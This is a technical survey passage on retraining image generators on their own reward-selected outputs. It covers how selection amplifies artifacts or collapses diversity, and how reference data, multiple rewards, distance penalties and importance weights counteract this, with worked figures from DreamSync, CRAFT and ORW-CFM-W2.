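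### Ten rounds on CIFAR-10

Ferbach and colleagues ran the loop on a flow-matching model trained on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The model takes no prompt, so the share of each class among its images shows how selection changes the model's output. In each of ten rounds, they generated 50,000 images, kept 2,500 by K-choice selection, and retrained the model. The reward came from an image classifier with 92% accuracy on real test images.

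In the first run, the reward was five times the classifier's probability that the image showed an airplane. The average reward rose in every round, and the model collapsed to generating airplanes. The theorem predicts this collapse because the reward depended only on the airplane probability.

The second run better illustrates an artifact of selection. Its reward was 15 times the classifier's highest class probability, so it favoured images that were easy to recognise, whatever they showed. The classifier is more confident about some classes than others, so the reward was not neutral between classes, though a developer might reasonably regard it as neutral. The class shares moved steadily apart over the ten rounds. Three independent runs gave similar curves, so the drift was not due to chance in sampling.

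FID rose sharply in both experiments. Ferbach and colleagues attribute most of the rise to uneven class shares rather than worse images. Precision, the share of generated images that resemble real ones, increased. By this measure, the confidence reward improved individual images even though it skewed the mix of classes.

The third run used the same confidence reward, but two thirds of each round's training data were real images. The class shares stayed roughly equal. The average reward rose for a while and then levelled off, and FID changed much less than before.

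In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) repeated the set-up without real data but alternated between rewards that each favoured a different class. They used entropy to measure how evenly the images were spread over the ten classes. It is 0 if all the images belong to one class and 2.30 if all the classes are equally common.

| Rewards used for selection | Class entropy | FID |
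|---|---|---|
| One | 0.032 | 100.0 |
| Two, used equally often | 1.098 | 77.6 |
| Two, used 30% and 70% of the time | 0.036 | 83.2 |
| Three, used equally often | 1.357 | 64.2 |
| Five, used equally often | 1.687 | 35.9 |

With five rewards, the images were about as diverse as if they were spread evenly over 5.4 classes. Falahati and colleagues prove that when two rewards favour clearly different images, each group's final share approaches the fraction of selections made with its reward. A 30:70 split should then give an entropy of about 0.61. They measured 0.036, which is almost complete collapse, so alternation with this unequal split preserved much less diversity than the theory predicts. Alternation also doesn't protect against a flaw that every reward favours, because the flaw becomes more likely whichever reward is used.

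### How much reference data prevents runaway growth

Reference data changes the update to

p_{t+1}(x) = α·p_ref(x) + (1 − α)·p_t(x)·H(x)

where p_ref is the distribution of the reference images and α is their share of the training data. If the loop starts from p_ref, Ferbach and colleagues show that the average of exp(r) stays above its starting value in every later round, so the model keeps some improvement. They also limit how far it can drift. Provided that α is greater than (K − 1)/K,

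KL(p_t‖p_ref) ≤ log(α / (1 − K(1 − α)))

The proof uses only the fact that H never exceeds K. If every image is currently at most c times as common as in the reference data, then after another round every image is at most α + (1 − α)·K·c times as common. Setting this equal to c gives c = α/(1 − K(1 − α)), an upper bound that holds in every later round. Best-of-n selection makes an image at most n times as common among the winners, so the same bound holds with n in place of K.

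The guarantee requires a large share of reference data. With K = 2 and α = 2/3, no image or flaw can become more than twice as common as in the reference data, and the KL divergence stays below 0.69. With K = 4, α must exceed 75%, and at 80% a flaw could still become four times as common. With K = 20, α must exceed 95%. The CIFAR-10 run that stayed stable used two-thirds real data, which satisfies the condition only for K = 2. It kept one image in 20, so the theorem did not cover it if each winner came from its own group of 20. Stability evidently requires less real data than the proof does.

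Zhao and colleagues found the exact limit for very large K, which gives a more useful idea of how much reference data is enough. With w(x) = exp(r(x)) and c* the average of w under the final distribution p*,

p*(x) = α·p_ref(x) / (1 − (1 − α)·w(x)/c*)

Take the oversaturated images again, which are 2% of the original model's output and have a reward advantage of 0.5, and use samples from the original model as reference data. If all other images have equal rewards, the formula gives these final shares:

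| Share of reference data | 10% | 25% | 50% | 67% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final share of images with the flaw | 75% | 39% | 5.0% | 2.9% |

The final share of images with the flaw changes steeply around a reference share of 39%, which is 1 − e^(−0.5). Below this level, selection multiplies a rare flaw faster than reference data dilutes it, so the flaw becomes common, while above it dilution is faster. If the reference data were real photographs without the flaw, any share above 39% would eliminate it, but a 25% share would still leave it in 36% of images. A stronger preference for the flaw raises the threshold, to 63% for an advantage of 1.

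Zhao and colleagues also examined how sensitive the loop is to errors in the reward. Without reference data, an arbitrarily small error can change the final distribution completely. If two kinds of image have rewards of 1.00 and 0.99, the first eventually takes over. If an error lowers the first kind's score by 0.02, the second takes over instead. But this result describes the limit, which may take very many rounds to approach. With a gap of 0.01, each round changes the odds between the two kinds by only 1%, or about 10% over ten rounds. For a developer who stops after a few rounds, errors this small matter little, but an error of 0.5 matters a great deal.

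With enough reference data, again meaning α > (K − 1)/K, a small reward error can have only a small effect however long the loop runs. For K = 4 and 90% reference data, a reward error of at most 0.1 can shift at most 1.7% of the model's output. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the loop always converges at finite K with less reference data. All their results hold separately for each prompt, which makes them relevant to text-to-image models, although a real network shares its parameters between prompts and cannot fit each one independently.

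Reference data protects against drift but does not correct a bad reward. When Wei and Zhang mixed real CIFAR-10 images into their sabotaged loop, the class shares moved back towards the real data's shares, but not towards what the honest users preferred. Adding enough reference data to suppress a selected artifact will also remove part of the improvement that selection was meant to bring.

### Retraining without selection

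If a model trains on its own unselected images, the theory predicts no change, because every image has H = 1 and perfect training would reproduce the model's current distribution. Real models still get worse, so the damage must come from the finite number of samples and from imperfect training.

*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports CIFAR-10 experiments that trained a new diffusion model from scratch in each round, using only images from the previous round. Early models produced new pictures, but after several rounds the models could only copy their training images. The average distance from a generated image to the nearest training image fell almost exponentially from round to round. The decline was slowest with 32,768 training images, and with 1,024, the model was already copying in the first round.

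The training images were also clustering more tightly, though their number stayed the same and the clusters together still covered much of the original range. Shi and colleagues estimated each training set's entropy from the distances between neighbouring images. This entropy had a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of the novelty measure, which suggests that clustered data is easier to memorise. Choosing training images to keep the entropy high slowed the decline.

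Expert iteration can cause this damage in addition to the effects of the reward, and the two are easy to confuse. Nearly all of BAGEL's loss of diversity, for example, came from training on its own images rather than from the reward weighting. Strict selection may worsen the damage by shrinking the training set. A loop that keeps 2,500 of 50,000 images trains on a set much closer to the sizes at which Shi and colleagues saw rapid copying. Their rates do not carry over directly, however, because fine-tuning starts from a network that can already generate varied images. To separate the two causes, a developer could run the same number of rounds with images chosen at random. If a flaw grows equally fast in that control run, the reward model is not causing its growth.

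Mixing in real data helps here too, without creating a conflict between stability and reward. Ferbach and colleagues prove that a model retrained on a mixture of real and unselected generated images returns to the best fit of the real data if it starts close enough to that fit. Their proof allows any fraction of generated data, as long as the best model the network can represent is close enough to the real distribution, whereas an earlier proof allowed at most one third. With selection, the real distribution is no longer a fixed point, and retraining settles at a compromise between the real data and the reward.

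### Preferences that change with exposure

A reward model normally stays fixed during expert iteration. If a developer retrains it on people's choices among the generator's latest images, the generator can influence its own future reward. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, model this by moving users' preferences a small step towards the average features of the generator's images after each round.

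Without reference data, the final result depends on the starting point. Any kind of image can take over if it is common enough at the start and users already lean towards it, because its growing share strengthens the preference that made it grow. On CIFAR-10, simulated users who initially preferred airplanes raised the share of airplane images from about 10% to more than 95% over 20 rounds, while users who initially preferred cats moved the same model towards cats. Changing how fast preferences moved had little effect, which suggests that the initial preference mostly determined the outcome in these runs.

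The share of airplanes grew more slowly than the theory predicts for a model that copies the selected images exactly. With this experiment's reward scale, a perfect large-K update would have raised their share from 10% to 94% in the first round. But only about 1,000 of the 10,000 candidates showed airplanes, too few to fill the 5,000-image training set without repeats, and 1,000 training steps may not have been enough for the model to copy the selected images fully. The calculations for perfect loops therefore predict the direction of drift better than its speed.

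When real images made up 90% of the training data, the class shares stayed close to equal from both starting points. Wei and colleagues prove that enough reference data leads to a single outcome regardless of the initial preferences, but at this reward scale their theorem applies only if fewer than one in a billion training images is generated. The experiment therefore supports the claim that practical amounts of real data can work much more strongly than the theorem does.

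The choice of reference images matters as well as their number. Wei and colleagues tried to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks each at 8% or more of the output when users initially preferred airplanes. A training set with 50% real images, spread evenly over the classes, left all four below 8%, with ships at 5.9%. With only 33% real images, chosen mainly to support the classes at risk, all four were still above 8% after 20 rounds. The method requires the developer to know in advance which classes are at risk.

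Other extensions add more participants. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) studies a process in which the model's owner filters the images and the public then chooses among those that remain. It proves that no repeated selection of this kind can simultaneously preserve diversity, give both sides equal influence and make the result independent of the starting point. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) considers several models that train on one another's outputs, so a preference applied to one model's images can alter another's. A developer who uses a stronger generator's images as candidates, as Dong and colleagues suggested for RAFT, would import any preferences that earlier selection had built into that generator.

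## Requiring several rewards to agree: DreamSync and CRAFT

Reference data slows the spread of a flaw but also removes part of the improvement. Another defence is to add an image to the training set only if several reward models score it highly. If one reward model scores a flawed image highly, another might still give it a low score. DreamSync uses two scores over three rounds, and CRAFT uses three scores in a single round.

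### DreamSync's two filters

In *DreamSync*, Sun, Fu and colleagues (2025) had a language model, PaLM 2, write the training prompts from a few hand-written examples. For each prompt, PaLM 2 also wrote questions with known answers, such as how many sheep the picture should contain, and removed any question without a single clear answer. This produced 28,250 prompts with an average of 8.5 questions each.

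The image model generates eight candidates per prompt, and each candidate must pass two filters:

1. BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about pictures, must answer at least 90% of the prompt's questions as expected.
2. VILA, which predicts aesthetic quality, must give the image at least 0.6.

If several candidates pass, the one with the highest VILA score enters the training set. If none pass, no image from that prompt is added. An earlier version of the paper, *DreamSync* (2023), reports that one round generated 80,000 images from 10,000 prompts and kept 2,000 to 3,000 of them. Training a rank-128 LoRA adapter on the selected images took about four hours on four A6000 GPUs.

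The question filter requires every answer to be right for prompts with nine or fewer questions, because one wrong answer out of nine gives only 89%. The aesthetic filter is looser, because the original SDXL already averages 0.609 on the test prompts. But the final choice among passing images depends on VILA alone, so a flaw that raises an image's VILA score can still give it an advantage.

### Smaller gains after the first round

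The share of prompts with a passing image rose from 26.55% in the first round to 29.77% in the second and 30.90% in the third. Each round filters images from the latest model, so the first round of training added 3.2 percentage points and the second added 1.1. If each round used 10,000 different prompts, the difference between two rounds would have a standard error of about 0.65 points, so the second increase could be due to chance.

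The gains in test scores are also smaller. TIFA is a benchmark of 4,000 prompts in which BLIP-2 answers questions about the generated images. The VILA score, multiplied by 100 here, again measures visual appeal.

| SDXL | TIFA | Visual appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.5 | 60.9 |
| After one round | 84.7 | 62.8 |
| After three rounds | 85.2 | 64.3 |

The first round produced 71% of the total gain on TIFA and 56% of the total gain in visual appeal. The second and third rounds together added 0.5 points on TIFA and 1.5 points in visual appeal. On average, each of these rounds gained 21% as much as the first on TIFA and 39% as much in visual appeal. In a perfect best-of-8 loop with normally distributed rewards, the average would be about 57%, so the narrowing spread of rewards probably explains only part of the slowdown. Fixed thresholds may also contribute, since they select less strongly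 as the model improves, whereas ReST raised its threshold at each step. Sun, Fu and colleagues stopped after three rounds because of diminishing returns.

Sun, Fu and colleagues also tested each filter separately for one round. With only the question filter, SDXL scored 84.8 on TIFA and 61.9 for visual appeal, as measured by VILA. With only the VILA filter, it scored 83.8 and 61.7. Using both gave 84.7 and 62.8, the highest visual appeal of the three, with a TIFA score only 0.1 below the best. They suggest that images which match their prompts may also look better.

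Stable Diffusion 1.4 gained less than SDXL, rising from 76.6 to 77.6 on TIFA and from 44.6 to 44.9 for visual appeal. It had more room to improve, but it generated fewer good images to learn from. So few passed that DreamSync had to lower the thresholds to 0.85 and 0.5.

### What people and other models made of DreamSync's images

BLIP-2 both selected the training images and graded TIFA, so the diffusion model could have learned to exploit BLIP-2's mistakes. Sun, Fu and colleagues checked this by grading TIFA with a different question-answering model, PaLI. The score rose by 1.93 points, from 90.09 to 92.02, compared with 1.7 points under BLIP-2. On DSG-1k, a set of 1,060 prompts from sources unrelated to the training prompts, the score under PaLI rose from 83.4 to 86.3.

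Human raters confirmed the improvement. Three of them answered about eight questions for each DSG-1k prompt, and the share of correct details rose from 70.9% to 74.3%. In a smaller test, three of the paper's authors compared pairs of images for 200 prompts and chose the one that better matched the prompt. The result was a tie, 50.08 to 49.92, and all three agreed on only 42.5% of the prompts. *DreamSync* attributes this to the broad question, but the tie also suggests that the improvement is hard to notice without checking each detail.

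The evidence on visual quality is weaker. ImageReward, which was not used for selection, rose from 0.878 to 1.020 on TIFA's prompts, but the only direct measure of visual appeal was VILA, which was also used to pick the winning images. The raters answered questions about what the images showed, not how well it was drawn. The 2023 version reports that texture detail and shadows got worse in some images, for example in the shadow of a bus and the façade of a temple. Images with these flaws could pass both filters, since a bus is still recognizable when its shadow is poorly drawn. Without a control run on randomly chosen images, it is unclear whether selection caused the flaws.

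### CRAFT: 100 training images from 40,000 or more

In *CRAFT*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.5 on only 100 images, selected from the 40,000 or 50,000 they generated. They started with 10,000 prompts and used a language model, Qwen-Plus, to rewrite them in more descriptive words. By the paper's formula, they generated one image from each original prompt and one from each of its four rewrites, or 50,000 in total. But they describe the experiment as using four images per prompt, which would make 40,000.

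The filter requires at least one image from the rewrites to beat the image from the original prompt on HPS v2.1, PickScore and the aesthetic predictor at the same time. All scores use the original prompt, so an image that departs from it because of a rewrite should score badly. After filtering, 2,312 samples remained. Sun, Xie and colleagues ranked these by a weighted average of the three rescaled scores (0.4 for HPS, 0.4 for PickScore and 0.2 for aesthetics) and kept the top 100.

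If rewriting had no effect and the three scores were unrelated, about 5,000 of 40,000 images would pass, spread over about 3,300 prompts. The actual number was lower, so either rewriting often reduced one of the scores or the scores partly conflict.

Unlike best-of-n, CRAFT trains the model to make, from a short prompt, an image that it previously made from a better prompt, so some of the gain comes from Qwen-Plus's rewriting rather than from selection among random seeds. The limit on how much best-of-n can multiply the frequency of a flaw no longer applies, because a rewritten prompt can produce images that the original almost never would. CRAFT's final ranking also compares scores across prompts, a practice that RAFT's developers had abandoned.

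### The weighted loss and its proof

CRAFT multiplies each selected image's denoising loss by its advantage, which compares the image's combined reward with others for the same prompt:

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

Four images with rewards of 0.60, 0.62, 0.66 and 0.72 would have advantages of −1.09, −0.65, 0.22 and 1.53. Rewards of 0.600, 0.602, 0.606 and 0.612 would give the same advantages, so tiny differences can count as much as large ones. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) attributes over-optimisation in reinforcement learning to this effect. In its HPSv2 training run, the reward kept rising while the images became severely oversaturated at around step 160. CRAFT trains SDXL for only 200 steps on a fixed set, so the effect has less opportunity to build up.

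Sun, Xie and colleagues present the loss as a lower bound on the objective of group-based reinforcement learning, which makes images with above-average rewards more likely:

J(θ) = average of A_i·p_θ(x_i|c) / p_old(x_i|c)

Here p_old is the model before the update. The proof, in the supplement to *CRAFT*, has four main steps:

1. Write the probability ratio as exp(Δ_i), where Δ_i = log p_θ(x_i|c) − log p_old(x_i|c).
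2. Replace each log-probability with minus the weighted denoising error M_i, plus a constant. Then Δ_i becomes M_i(old) − M_i(θ).
3. For a small update, replace exp(Δ_i) with 1 + Δ_i.
4. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the 1 disappears. This leaves J(θ) ≈ C − average of A_i·M_i(θ), where C does not depend on the new network.

Reducing the weighted loss therefore raises J to first order, but the argument does not establish a lower bound. The denoising loss only bounds the log-probability, while step 2 treats the relation as exact. In step 3, exp(Δ) ≥ 1 + Δ gives a lower bound when the advantage is positive and an upper bound when it is negative, and every group with unequal rewards contains both positive and negative advantages.

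The derivation also assumes a small update and images generated from the original prompt. CRAFT makes up to 200 updates, mostly on images generated from rewritten prompts, and omits the theorem's weights on noise levels. The proof therefore supports the choice of loss but guarantees little about the trained model. Even if the bound held, selection could still favor artifacts, because the objective J includes the errors in the combined reward and has no KL penalty.

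### What the 100 images taught SDXL

Sun, Xie and colleagues compared CRAFT with ordinary fine-tuning on the same 100 images. The scores below are for SDXL on prompts from Pick-a-Pic, a collection of human preferences.

| Training | HPS v2.1 | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.95 | 5.844 | 0.649 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30.91 | 6.040 | 1.110 |
| CRAFT | 32.18 | 6.080 | 1.308 |

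Ordinary fine-tuning achieved 70% of CRAFT's gain on both HPS and ImageReward, so most of the improvement was possible without the weights. A second comparison varied which of the 2,312 samples were used for training. Its scores are not directly comparable with those above.

| Training images | Steps | HPS v2.1 | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,312 | 1,000 | 32.20 | 6.08 | 0.987 |
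| Lowest-scoring 500 | 500 | 31.86 | 5.94 | 1.040 |
| Random 500 | 500 | 33.10 | 6.07 | 1.110 |
| Top 100 | 200 | 33.23 | 6.13 | 1.138 |

The model trained on the random 500 scored higher on HPS and ImageReward than the one trained on the full set, although the random images should be no better on average. This challenges Sun, Xie and colleagues' conclusion that careful selection of high-quality images is critical. Shorter training may account for much of the difference. The model trained on the top 100 scored only slightly higher than the one trained on the random 500, by 0.13 on HPS and 0.028 on ImageReward.

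With a batch size of 128, training for 200 steps uses each of the 100 images about 256 times. Scores still rose on thousands of new prompts, so the model did more than memorise. A hundred images cannot cover many subjects, so the improvement on new prompts probably came mostly from a general style that the reward models favour.

The paper's claimed speedups, up to 220 times over earlier methods, are based only on the time for final fine-tuning. For SDXL, this took 4.0 hours on an H100, while generating and filtering the candidates took another 20.1. Including those steps reduces CRAFT's speedup over DPO training from 159.5 times to 26.5. Its speedup over SPO, which creates preference pairs during training and took 63 hours, falls from 15.8 times to 2.6.

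CRAFT runs only one round and leaves repeated rounds to future work. Neither CRAFT nor DreamSync reports the mean scores of the selected images, so retention can't be calculated for either.

### Checking CRAFT with scores outside the filter

CRAFT did not use two of its main measures, ImageReward and MPS, for selection. MPS is a preference model that covers aesthetics, detail and match to the prompt. Both scores rose on every prompt set, with MPS going from 11.36 to 12.53 on Pick-a-Pic. Participants in a user study also preferred CRAFT to the methods it was compared with.

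A reward model that was not used to select images can still share the errors of those that were. *Guidance Matters* (2026), which shares four authors with *CRAFT*, raised SDXL's classifier-free guidance scale from 5.5 to 20. Raising the scale this far tends to oversaturate images. HPSv2 and ImageReward scores increased even when image quality suffered. If CRAFT made SDXL's colours stronger, a higher ImageReward score would not show that the images had improved.

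GenEval provides a more independent check. CRAFT raised SDXL's score from 55.05 to 57.97, but *Guidance Matters* obtained a similar rise, from 55.84 to 58.13, just by increasing the guidance scale from 5.5 to 8.81. CRAFT also raised accuracy on two-object prompts from 71% to 86%, far more than stronger guidance did, while its counting accuracy fell from 43% to 37%. Stronger guidance therefore doesn't explain everything CRAFT learned. Comparing CRAFT with the original SDXL at several guidance scales would show how much stronger guidance does explain.

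### When agreement keeps a flaw out

Suppose 2% of a model's images are oversaturated, and oversaturation doubles an image's chance of passing one filter. With that filter alone, the share among selected images rises to 3.9%. The effect of adding a second filter depends on how it treats the flaw:

| Effect of oversaturation on passing the second filter | Share after both filters |
|---|---|
| Halves the chance | 2.0% |
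| No effect | 3.9% |
| Doubles the chance | 7.5% |

These figures assume that the two filters' errors are otherwise unrelated. If both filters favour the flaw, requiring them to agree spreads it faster than using either one alone, and the effect compounds over repeated rounds, as in the earlier calculations of artifact growth.

CRAFT's filter can help reject oversaturated images. *Guidance Matters* compared standard guidance with APG, a guidance method designed to reduce oversaturation. APG's image scored higher on HPSv2 for only 20% of Pick-a-Pic prompts, but higher on the aesthetic predictor for 56%. An oversaturated image that wins on HPS may therefore fail on the aesthetic score. CRAFT's final ranking protects less against oversaturation because aesthetics has a weight of only 0.2.

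Distorted limbs and fused objects are harder to exclude. HPS and the aesthetic predictor had accuracies of 53% and 42% on the image pairs that Hong and colleagues assembled. If their errors were independent, the clean image would win only 45% of the pairs on which the two agreed:

0.53·0.42 / (0.53·0.42 + 0.47·0.58) = 0.45

HPS alone would do better. Combining scores with independent errors helps only when each score is better than chance at recognising the flaw. Checking the image's contents may not help either. An object detector gave both images the same score in 143 of the 202 pairs, and a language model fine-tuned to judge whether images match their prompts did so in 149. DreamSync's question filter could have the same weakness, because a distorted tennis racket can still count as a tennis racket.

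Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse the average of several scores, which is how CRAFT ranks its final candidates. If J scores each have error variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the variance of the average error is

σ²·(1/J + ρ·(J − 1)/J)

Averaging three scores with independent errors reduces the typical error by 42%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the reduction is only 18%, and adding more scores can never raise it above 29%. CRAFT's three reward models all build on CLIP, so their errors are probably somewhat correlated. DreamSync uses two reward models, which differ more in what they measure.

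Comparing the scores of several reward models cannot detect an error they all share. If every model adds the same bonus for saturated colour, their scores are identical to those accurate models would give if saturated images really were better. Afrin and Shihab prove that telling these cases apart requires outside evidence or further assumptions.

Experiments on language models show the same limit. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that combining reward models reduced reward hacking, especially when the models had different pretraining, but did not eliminate it, because the models shared some errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), rewards from a group of evaluators kept rising during long training while accuracy on mathematics problems fell.

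A score designed to detect the flaw can help more than another general score. Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro-1B on HPS and measured realism with GPT-4o, which was not used in training. Adding an object detector to the reward raised realism from 0.45 to 0.48, while adding their artifact detector raised it to 0.58. The aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55, which they attribute to less exaggerated colour.

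*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* also targets particular flaws. It varies brightness, contrast and saturation while training its preference model so that the score depends less on them, and it adds a separate penalty for known forms of reward hacking. The penalty can still miss flaws that its developers have not noticed.

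## Two ways to stop repeated reweighting from collapsing: a distance penalty and importance weights

If every round applies the same selection, errors in the reward compound even when several reward models have to agree. Mixing in reference data slows this by diluting the selected images. Two methods from 2025 change the training objective instead. One penalises the model for moving away from the original model, and the other adjusts each image's weight to account for the selection already applied in earlier rounds.

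### How online weighting collapses

*Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization* trains a flow-matching model on weighted images drawn from the current model. Its method, ORW-CFM-W2, minimises

L(θ) = average of [w(x)·‖(ε − x) − v_θ‖² + β·‖v_θ − v_ref‖²]

Here x is a fresh image from the current model, and w(x) = exp(τ·r(x)) is its weight. v_θ and v_ref are the velocities that the current and original networks predict for the same noised image. The first term is the reward-weighted loss, which Lee and colleagues had applied to a fixed data set. The second term is the penalty, and β sets its strength.

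Without the penalty, perfect training tilts the model further in every round, as in the K-choice model with large K:

p_N(x) ∝ p_0(x)·exp(N·τ·r(x))

If a single image x* has the highest reward, every other image has a smaller weight. The ratio of that weight to w(x*) is below 1, so its Nth power shrinks to zero as N grows. The model therefore converges to a point mass at x* and generates the same image every time. This is the special case of Ferbach and colleagues' theorem with a single best image.

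Mild weights only delay the collapse. The experiments on Stable Diffusion 3 used τ = 0.1 and raw CLIP scores, so an image that scores 5 points above another gets 1.65 times its weight. After 20 perfect rounds, the higher-scoring image's probability relative to the other would have grown by a factor of about 22,000.

### A distance that a flow model can compute

The usual remedy is to penalize the KL divergence from the original model, but this requires image probabilities. Computing one for a flow model takes a lot of compute, because it means adding up a quantity along the whole path from noise to image. ORW-CFM-W2 uses the Wasserstein-2 distance instead. The squared distance, W₂², is the smallest average squared difference between paired images, over all ways of pairing one model's images with the other's.

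Finding the best pairing is impractical too, but there is an upper bound that needs only the two networks' predictions. The proof has four steps:

1. Start both models from the same noise, so that the gap between their partly denoised images is zero at first.
2. The gap grows for two reasons. The networks predict different velocities for the same input, and the original network predicts different velocities for different inputs. Assume that the second difference is at most L times the gap.
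3. Adding up this growth over the whole run limits the average squared gap between the finished images.
4. Pairing images by their starting noise is one possible pairing, and the best pairing can only do better.

The result is

W₂² ≤ e^(2L) · average of ‖v_θ − v_ref‖²

where the average covers all noise levels and the states that the fine-tuned model passes through. The factor e^(2L) can be very large (403 for L = 3), and the training loss leaves it out. A small penalty is therefore a sign of limited drift, but it guarantees little about the actual distance. Fan, Watkins and colleagues had already used a similar penalty on their weighted model, and the bound gives it a geometric meaning.

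### Where the penalised loop settles

The paper also gives a formula for the distribution after N rounds with the penalty:

p_N(x) ∝ p_0(x)·exp(N·τ·r(x) − β′·(D_0(x) + … + D_{N−1}(x)))

D_n(x) is the average squared difference between the two networks' predictions on noised copies of x after n rounds, and β′ is proportional to β. The derivation relies on the heuristic that training lowers an image's probability exponentially with its loss, which doesn't follow from the denoising loss itself. The model can still collapse under this formula. If the penalty on each image settles at a fixed value, the exponent keeps growing with N, and the model converges to the single image with the best balance of reward and penalty.

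The loss itself gives a clearer answer. For any noised image, the prediction that minimises it is a weighted average:

v = (w̄·v_w + β·v_ref)/(w̄ + β)

Here v_w is the ideal prediction without the penalty, and w̄ is the average weight of the clean images that could have produced the noised one. The original model's share of the prediction is ρ = β/(w̄ + β).

The distance penalty stops the collapse in a simple case where images differ only in their reward, the reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and ρ is the same everywhere. Each round, weighting raises the mean reward from m to m + τ, and the penalty reduces this to (1 − ρ)(m + τ). With τ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.2, the mean rises by 1.34 over five rounds and never by more than 2 in total. Without the penalty, it would rise by 2.5 over five rounds and keep rising. The final distribution is the original one tilted by exp(2r),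 so the loop settles at a fixed temperature, but the developer sets that temperature only indirectly, through τ and β.

The original model's share also depends on where the reward scale has its zero, a problem that exponential weights normally avoid. At a CLIP score of 29 and τ = 0.1, an image has a weight of about 18, so with β = 1 the original model's share is only 5%. Subtracting 29 from every score would raise that share to 50%.

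### "A cat in the sky"

The main test fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 with LoRA on the single prompt "a cat in the sky", with CLIP score as the reward. Diversity is the average distance between the CLIP encodings of the generated images, and each figure comes from 64 images. ReFT is another method that trains on the model's own images.

| Method | CLIP score | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.69 | 4.78 |
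| RAFT | 29.30 | 2.05 |
| RAFT with penalty | 30.88 | 2.81 |
| ReFT | 29.32 | 3.26 |
| ReFT with penalty | 32.03 | 3.63 |
| Online weighting | 33.63 | 3.47 |
| Online weighting with penalty (ORW-CFM-W2) | 35.46 | 4.21 |

Online weighting kept 88% of the original diversity with the penalty and 73% without it, while RAFT kept 59% and 43%. The paper describes the images from all three unpenalised methods as nearly identical, yet unpenalised online weighting scored higher for diversity than penalised RAFT, which supposedly avoided collapse. The diversity score evidently measures something other than how varied the images look.

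The comparison has no DDPO run. The paper argues that DDPO is impractical for flow models because it relies on frequent likelihood calculations.

The penalty raised the reward for every method. This is surprising because limiting how far a model moves should lower the reward, as it did when the same team trained a small CIFAR-10 model to make images that compress well. On Stable Diffusion 3, the unpenalised models may have narrowed too early, leaving little variation to select from. One prompt without repeated runs can't establish this, but a later experiment found the same effect. *Fine-tuning Flow Matching Generative Models with Intermediate Feedback* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3 on a wider set of prompts with a method that also scores partly denoised images. Adding the penalty raised the model's CLIP score from 30.43 to 32.93.

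That experiment also shows that the penalty doesn't always protect diversity. Ordinary reward weighting with the penalty reached a CLIP score of 30.56, up from 29.37, but diversity fell by almost half, from 4.77 to 2.54.

### Scores outside the training reward

In *Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025) kept the CLIP score as the reward and tested the methods again with several measures not used in training.

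| Model | CLIP score | Diversity | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 29.27 | 5.08 | 5.53 | 0.97 | 20.81 |
| RAFT | 29.35 | 1.85 | 4.54 | 0.22 | 19.21 |
| ORW-CFM-W2 | 31.42 | 3.86 | 5.29 | 1.22 | 20.97 |
| ADRPO | 32.97 | 5.13 | 6.27 | 1.61 | 22.78 |

ORW-CFM-W2 improved ImageReward and PickScore slightly, but its aesthetic score fell, so part of its gain in CLIP score came from sacrificing appearance. RAFT did much worse. Its reward hardly rose and every other score in the table fell, which looks more like damage from training on a narrow set of its own images than over-optimisation. However, Fan, Cheng and colleagues found that RAFT raised ImageReward from 0.13 to 0.79 on their prompts. RAFT's results evidently depend heavily on the setup, and all three papers use RAFT as a baseline for a competing method.

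ADRPO, proposed by Fan, Wei and colleagues, varies the penalty from image to image. It subtracts the prompt's average reward from each image's reward and limits the result, A, to between −1 and 1. The denoising loss is then weighted by A and the penalty by 1 − A. An image with A = 1 has no penalty, while one with A = −1 has a penalty weight of 2 and a negative loss weight, which pushes the model away from that image. The two weights add up to 1, which keeps negative weights from driving the loss towards minus infinity. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes ADRPO as a generalisation of ORW-CFM-W2. Because ADRPO introduced negative weights and a variable penalty together, its better scores don't show which of the two helped.

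### Dividing out what earlier rounds did

If the target is the tilted distribution p*(x) ∝ p_0(x)·exp(r(x)/α), one perfect round with weights exp(r(x)/α) reaches it. Repeating the round with the same weights overshoots the target, because the temperature falls to α/2 after two rounds and α/N after N rounds.

Denker, Padhy and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Importance Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models*, prevent this with importance weights, which compare the target with the model that produced the samples:

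p*(x)/p_k(x) ∝ exp(r(x)/α) · p_0(x)/p_k(x)

The second factor cancels the changes made in earlier rounds. Suppose a model makes two kinds of image equally often, and exp(r/α) is three times as large for the first kind. The target is then 75% of the first kind and 25% of the second. Repeating the plain weights would raise the first kind's share to 75%, 90% and then 96% over three rounds. With importance weights, the first kind has a weight of 3 × 0.50/0.75 = 2 in the second round, and the second kind has a weight of 1 × 0.50/0.25 = 2. These weights are equal, so the first kind's share stays at 75%.

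The ratio p_0/p_k for a finished image is too hard to compute, but the ratio for its denoising path is not. As in DDPO, the sampler must add Gaussian noise at every step. Let ε_i be the noise drawn at step i, and d_i the difference between the two models' average next states, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Then

log(p_0(path)/p_k(path)) = −Σ (½‖d_i‖² + d_i·ε_i), summed over the steps

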